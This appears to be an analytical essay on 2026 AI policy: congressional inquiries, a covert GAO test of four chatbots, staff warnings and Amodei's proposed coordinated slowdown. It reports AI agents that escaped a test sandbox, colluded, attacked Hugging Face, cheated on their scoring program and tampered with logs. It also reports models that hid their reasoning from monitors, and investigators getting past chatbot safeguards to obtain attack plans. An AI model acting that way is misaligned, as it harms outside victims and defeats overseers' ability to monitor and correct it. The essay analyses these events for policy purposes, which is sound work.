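The members who spoke afterwards focused on misuse. Punchbowl paraphrased Garbarino as saying that models might act without human prompting, but his examples were of people using them to shut off a gas pipeline or raise the chlorine in a town's water. Such examples support controlling who can use a model much more than they support limiting the building of one. Even careful screening of customers would not help if a developer couldn't control its own system.

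Karnofsky had suggested a different kind of demonstration, in which researchers catch a model looking for chances to misbehave. Anthropic didn't show the committee anything like that, as far as public accounts show. It may have had nothing so clear to present in May. One of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in April, but the company took about three months to notice, according to the follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office. Once AI companies disclosed such incidents that summer, lawmakers no longer had to rely on a staged example.

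## Escaped agents and a government test, 2026

In July 2026, two months after Anthropic's demonstration to the House committee, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, though nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. That spring, government investigators had tested four companies' chatbots without telling the companies. Both cases gave policymakers evidence that the developers had not selected.

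### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

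Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on OpenAI's test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Because the victim noticed the attack first, OpenAI had little say in whether it became public.

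The case resembles the example of an AI system that cuts an electricity bill by breaking into the utility's computer. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could perform, and some of them broke into a stranger's systems to get a better score. METR's account doesn't suggest that they wanted to hurt anyone. About 500 agents didn't take part in the attack, and at least one refused to after deciding that another agent's behaviour was malicious.

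### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

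The agents' own records were also a problem. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer can't rehearse an accident, but investigators have to reconstruct it from records that may be false.

One reader of a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* commented that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms on the independent inquiry and then taken full credit for allowing it. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and thought a law should require this for serious incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily.

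METR also wants deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. This could take weeks or months, so six days was enough only for a first look, though that was still much more than outsiders got after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

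### The breaches at three organisations

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic took three months to notice these breaches, which matters for anyone who expects accidents to serve as warnings. It found them only by looking back, and unlike Hugging Face, these victims had not raised a public alarm first. If a developer and its victims both miss a breach, policymakers never hear of it, so the number of known incidents is a minimum.

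### Evidence about control

A legislator learned almost nothing from the bank demonstration about whether anyone could control Mythos, but an attack that nobody requested is more informative. Suppose she had thought there was a 10% chance that OpenAI's methods could not control its agents, and that such an attack was five times as likely if they couldn't. By Bayes' rule, an attack raises her odds that they can't from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%.

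The factor of five is invented, and OpenAI could argue for a lower one. It had put the agents in a test that rewarded breaking into computers, so the attack may be stronger evidence that the test was badly designed than of how the agents behave in ordinary use. With a factor of two, her probability rises only to about 18%.

The incident also did less to advertise the technology, because a defence minister who reads that 700 agents joined an attack their developer didn't order has reason to worry about his own side's systems too.

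### A covert test by Congress's investigators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked how people could misuse such tools. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* dates the test to May 2026, while ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) dates it to April.

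The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. They tested each chatbot once. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past the safeguards every time and had usable information within 12 hours, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. After consulting experts, GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. It did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot had produced which plan.

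One company told GAO that the model had given harmless answers to about a third of more than 300 prompts, refused another third, and suggested something safer in response to others. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted. A high refusal rate is poor protection against a persistent user. If a safeguard stops 99% of harmful requests, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

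The companies replied that they had improved their systems since the spring. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also told GAO that three responses had fallen short of its policies, and that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had produced them. This is a weak defence, because the older model had also refused requests until the investigators found a way round its safeguards. A fair test of Astra would let the investigators look for new ways round its safeguards too.

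But the complaint about age does expose a problem with slow public testing. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, about six months after the test. By then, OpenAI had released a new flagship model, so legislators were reading about a product it had already replaced.

Anthropic made a stronger criticism, pointing out that GAO had not compared the results with what the same investigators could have found without a chatbot. They might have produced an equally good plan in 12 hours with a search engine. They had also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Officials who saw Rocco Casagrande's box of test tubes in 2023 had the same trouble judging how much the AI had contributed.

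GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies. Even if the investigators had only a 47% chance of success against each chatbot, they would succeed against all four about one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that the safeguards often failed, but it doesn't show that they would always fail.

Walsh said the companies were not fully in control of their products. That is true of the safeguards, but the problem at Hugging Face was different. The chatbots gave dangerous help because a user worked hard to get it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had asked them to attack.

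### Warnings from staff

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. On 8 September, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days.

Ted Lieu and Mike Johnson, who had hosted Sam Altman's dinner for Congress in 2023, reacted differently. Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require developers to include a "kill switch" that a person could use to stop an AI system. Johnson, now the Speaker, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. One senior Democrat said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility.

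Coxon gave up shares to speak, which is a reason to take him seriously, whereas a company may gain customers by calling its model dangerous. His loss shows that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. He was also reporting an opinion, which a legislator can't test as she could test a claim about a software flaw.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that staff had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, and some people thought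 the companies should stop training new ones altogether.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, although Anthropic had dealt with the danger of Mythos by withholding it from the public.

If the sources are right, the companies have much more alarming evidence than legislators have seen. But the two dozen sources were anonymous, and their accounts are not independent because they are colleagues who discuss the same tests with each other. Outsiders would have to examine the models to check the claims. Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*.

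### Which inquiries had legal force

On 10 August, Casar and Doris Matsui led 29 House members in a letter to OpenAI, and 22 members wrote to Anthropic. They asked how OpenAI monitored agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls. They also cited a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026).

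Companies don't have to answer such letters. A congressional committee can compel answers with a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls that power, and the House members who wrote in August were Democrats in a Republican Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has more power over companies because courts can enforce its demands for documents. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

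On 5 October, the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google under oath. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outside evaluators the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company wouldn't release models it didn't consider safe, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Her answer leaves the decision with OpenAI. Dwyer also acknowledged that voluntary promises were not enough to guarantee safety. Alice Friend of Google said nobody had a rigorous enough scientific basis to put exact probabilities on some catastrophic risks.

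| Inquiry | Date in 2026 or 2027 | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from House Democrats | 10 August | Nothing |
| Senators' demands for information | September | Nothing without a subpoena |
| FTC investigation | Confirmed 30 September | Documents and testimony |
| New York City Council hearing | 5 October | Truthful testimony from witnesses |
| Hearings in the new Congress | From January | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues subpoenas |

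None of these inquiries could by itself stop a company from training a model.

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a special committee on AI. Republican Ted Cruz opposes the idea but hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

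Other scandals will also take up the investigators' time. The latest entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker, from late November, concern the chipmaker Nvidia and export controls.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call for the new hearings to be public. In 2023, the Senate held nine private forums where technology executives had privileged access to senators, and the resulting report emphasised funding for AI and offered little on guardrails. Their advice also applies to the Mythos demonstration, which the public knows about only from attendees' conflicting accounts. A public hearing would leave a record that people could check, although some evidence, such as GAO's prompts, is too dangerous to publish.

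### Whether accidents are more persuasive, and what they cost

Accidents seem to have changed what lawmakers asked for. After the Mythos demonstration, members of the House committee mostly wanted federal agencies to have the model. After the July disclosures, their colleagues asked whether developers could control their systems. By December, the leading proposals in Congress included continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a kill switch, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These proposals are better suited to developers losing control of a model than to a model robbing a bank on a user's instructions.

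The effect is hard to isolate. The senators' demands came two weeks after METR's report but in the same week as Coxon's warning, and an election was approaching. Calls for urgent action were much louder after the staff warnings than after the attack, so testimony from insiders may have mattered more than the accident. That testimony may have worked only because the accidents had already made the insiders sound less far-fetched.

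The new evidence did not persuade everyone. President Trump's administration said very little in public about the escaped agents, and in early August Trump complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". By early December, Congress still had not agreed on what a law should contain. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year.

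Critch's condition was $V < D$: a system too weak to kill everyone must be enough to convince governments. The July attack is encouraging on this point because it caused alarm while the damage was still limited. But it led to inquiries, not a binding federal rule, so it may take a more capable system (a higher $V$) to convince governments to pass a rule than to open an inquiry.

Relying on accidents to close that gap would be dangerous. Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked never agreed to take part in a demonstration, and nobody can control how bad the next accident will be. Suppose Congress would act only after five more serious accidents, and each has a 2% chance of being one humanity can't recover from. The chance of getting through all five is $0.98^5$, or about 90%, so waiting for that evidence would carry about a 10% risk of the catastrophe it was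 supposed to prevent.

Independent tests take much less effort and do much less harm. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot and did their tests without attacking anyone. But they could test only publicly available products. The people who spoke to Axios were worried about models that the companies had not yet released, which outside investigators can test only if the companies invite them or a law requires access.

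## The developers' request for a coordinated slowdown, 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help make a slowdown of AI development possible. Critch had expected developers to show outsiders their evidence and let them decide what to do. These employees also suggested what to do, though at first only in outline, and said that no company could do it alone.

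### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set safeguards for each level of dangerous ability a model might reach. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it had to stop developing and releasing such models. PC Gamer quotes a passage saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

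Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that the company's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that stops alone falls behind and leaves much of the danger in place.

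Yudkowsky and Critch accept much the same premise. But under the new condition, Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to stop when the leader is only slightly ahead, which is when developers take the greatest risks in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise it. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar promise.

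### What the staff letter asked for

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it, among them some chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatures later rose to 1,224.

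The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop those tools, with automated AI development as the main concern. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on his blog, thezvi, so a government could grant the whole request without delaying any models.

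Still, having the means of verification ready beforehand would help Critch's strategy, which could fail if governments respond too slowly.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. That may be too pessimistic. Suppose that a company values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
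|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | $r$ | 1 |

If $r = 4$, the comparison holds, because racing is better in both columns. But a company that fears its own haste might cause a catastrophe would put a lower value on racing alone. Let $r = 2$, and let $q$ be the chance that the rival slows down. The company then does better by slowing down when

$$3q > 2q + (1 - q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{1}{2}.$$

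With $r = 2$, a company will slow down if it has trustworthy evidence that its rival is slowing down. With $r = 4$, it will keep racing despite that evidence unless somebody punishes companies that race. The employees who signed the letter presumably think their companies would slow down given such evidence, or should. Karnofsky doesn't believe that all developers wish they could slow down, so he would expect some to keep racing unless punished.

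### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for it. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

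The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
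3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's proposal would not address most of what worried Amodei, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

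Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" of evidence, and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Yudkowsky would accept only part of this. He has argued that some problems may not appear until a system is already dangerous. If so, a year spent studying today's models would miss the worst problems. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents supports Amodei on one point, since the agents cheated, coordinated and tampered with logs even though they were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

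### Evaluators inside the companies

A resident evaluator can provide ongoing demonstrations of what models can do. The House committee saw only what Anthropic had arranged, and Congress's own investigators could test only public chatbots. Evaluators who work at the company can examine models still in training, including the kind of unreleased model that alarmed employees in the autumn.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may object to these in public as long as it doesn't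 reveal what they cover.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needed the company's approval to publish its findings. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information and won't need approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes the evaluators sound somewhat more independent than they are, because banks don't choose their examiners, who have the backing of a public authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that the two companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.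 Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, to protect their independence, evaluators must own no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially. The METR team is also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Six people may simply be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A small calculation suggests which problems they would miss. If they can read a tenth of the relevant records, chosen at random, and a problem leaves signs in $k$ of them, their chance of seeing at least one sign is about

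$$1 - 0.9^k.$$

The evaluators' chance of finding a problem is 88% if it appears in twenty records but only 10% if it appears in one. They would probably notice something like the 70,000 messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged, but they could much more easily miss a single well-hidden act of sabotage unless they knew where to look.

The first results from OpenAI were encouraging. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

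Evaluators can therefore supply the early, believable evidence that Critch's proposal depends on. But METR can't order a company to stop training, and its warnings will slow anyone down only if the company, its rivals or a government acts on them.

### How much time the pauses gained

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety. Part of that pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

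A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October.

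OpenAI alone decided when its systems were safe enough, and outsiders learned of the decision three weeks later. The pause achieved its stated purpose of repairing a leaky test environment, but that is a much smaller job than working out how to align the models inside it.

Anthropic's delay was closer to what Amodei had called for, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied. The company had nevertheless released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after the September call, on the grounds that they meant to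 moderate the pace, not to stop.

Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks uses up nearly half of it. But he had hoped to gain an extra year or two, and even one year would take almost nine such delays. The February argument therefore seems to hold only for long delays, since a leading company can delay for a few weeks alone and stay ahead, but would probably lose its lead if it delayed for years.

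### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The November announcement came with a proposal for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier developer. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build a more advanced successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

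The fourth principle is the most original. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that this is far shorter than the period Amodei wants in law. Safety research is exempt.

The table shows how many generations of models a developer could produce in a year if each generation had to finish its waiting period before building the next. The building times are invented.

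| Waiting period | 120 days to build | 30 days to build | 5 days to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 8.3 | 19.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

If building a new AI system takes 120 days, Anthropic's 90-day rule hardly matters. But if AI systems could build their successors in five days, the rule would cut the number of generations from 73 a year to fewer than four. This is sensible for a safety rule, since it slows development little when progress is slow and a great deal when progress is very fast.

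The table makes the rule look stricter than it is, because companies could keep using older models for the research while holding back the newest one. A company might also improve a model in many small steps and deny that any of them advanced the frontier. Abecassis made a similar complaint about the line that MAIM draws. Companies could also use the exemption for safety research to get around the rule, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too.

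Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their aim is closer to that of MIRI's proposed treaty, but an American law would cover only one country.

### What the American government agreed to

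On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It covers how companies check their systems, and none of its reported terms limits how fast they build them. The White House thus accepted something like Amodei's first step and declined the second.

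The government had used binding powers earlier in the summer, but only to limit the use of two finished models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Federal AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have called for a bill, but the White House may not welcome it. Overriding a Trump veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers, including many Republicans.

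### The talks between the United States and China

In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the American aims for the dialogue, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

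The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The clearest result was narrow. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Bessent's account doesn't confirm this, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" doesn't commit either country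 to anything specific. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

An incident channel is worth having even between rivals. If escaped agents from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, a quick explanation might keep the Chinese government from treating the attack as an act of war. But a country can report its accidents promptly and still develop AI as fast as it can.

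### Competition law

Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and if several companies promised each other to release fewer or weaker products, a court might treat them as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

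He also argued that because passing laws takes time, companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Shared testing standards wouldn't gain time the way a joint limit on the rate of progress would, but they are probably easier to defend in court because they don't directly limit what anyone sells.

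A waiting period set by law would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also write an exemption for safety agreements. Both solutions require legislation, which the companies hoped to do without in the short term, so competition law strengthens Critch's case for involving outsiders early.

### Whether the leaders would be writing their own rules

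Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November. A slowdown protects whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

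This is a reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the details, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea. A company in last place would also have a selfish motive for opposing one.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of hostile reactions on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, includes two objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He complains that rules suited to companies with many lawyers let established companies keep out newcomers, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have power over it. The first objection is weakened by the fact that rules limited to frontier developers would not apply to most start-ups, though they would still burden a challenger that had grown large enough to threaten the leaders. The second applies to any rule strong enough to work, including the ones Critch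 hoped for.

Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic from the other side in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi). Amodei has long defended building frontier models on the grounds that a successful, careful company induces others to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz replies that if even the best safety practices are inadequate, spreading them isn't worth speeding everybody up. This is hard to answer for anyone who accepts Amodei's own claim that AI is now advancing too fast for safety work to keep up.

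### Builders who don't slow down

A slowdown by two companies also depends on what other developers do. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the essayist Alberto argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and the others would struggle to catch up, so coordination would be fairly easy. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he supported Amodei's plan.

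China is the larger difficulty. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If American companies had a six-month lead and halved their speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the Chinese would catch up after a year. The Americans would have made six months' worth of progress in that year, so the slowdown would have delayed them by six months. Whatever the reduction in speed, the delay equals the original lead by the time the Chinese catch up. A unilateral American slowdown could therefore gain six to twelve months, and the year or two that Amodei wants would mostly require China to slow down as well.

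The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models, a slowdown would hold them back too and the lead would last longer. Amodei wants to strengthen this effect with limits on chip exports, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

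These measures make his third step harder. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the September proposal as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2023 article had predicted that Beijing would react to a treaty this way. China's leaders have little reason to agree to slow down at the request of a country that is also trying to keep them behind, unless they come to fear the technology more than losing to the United States.
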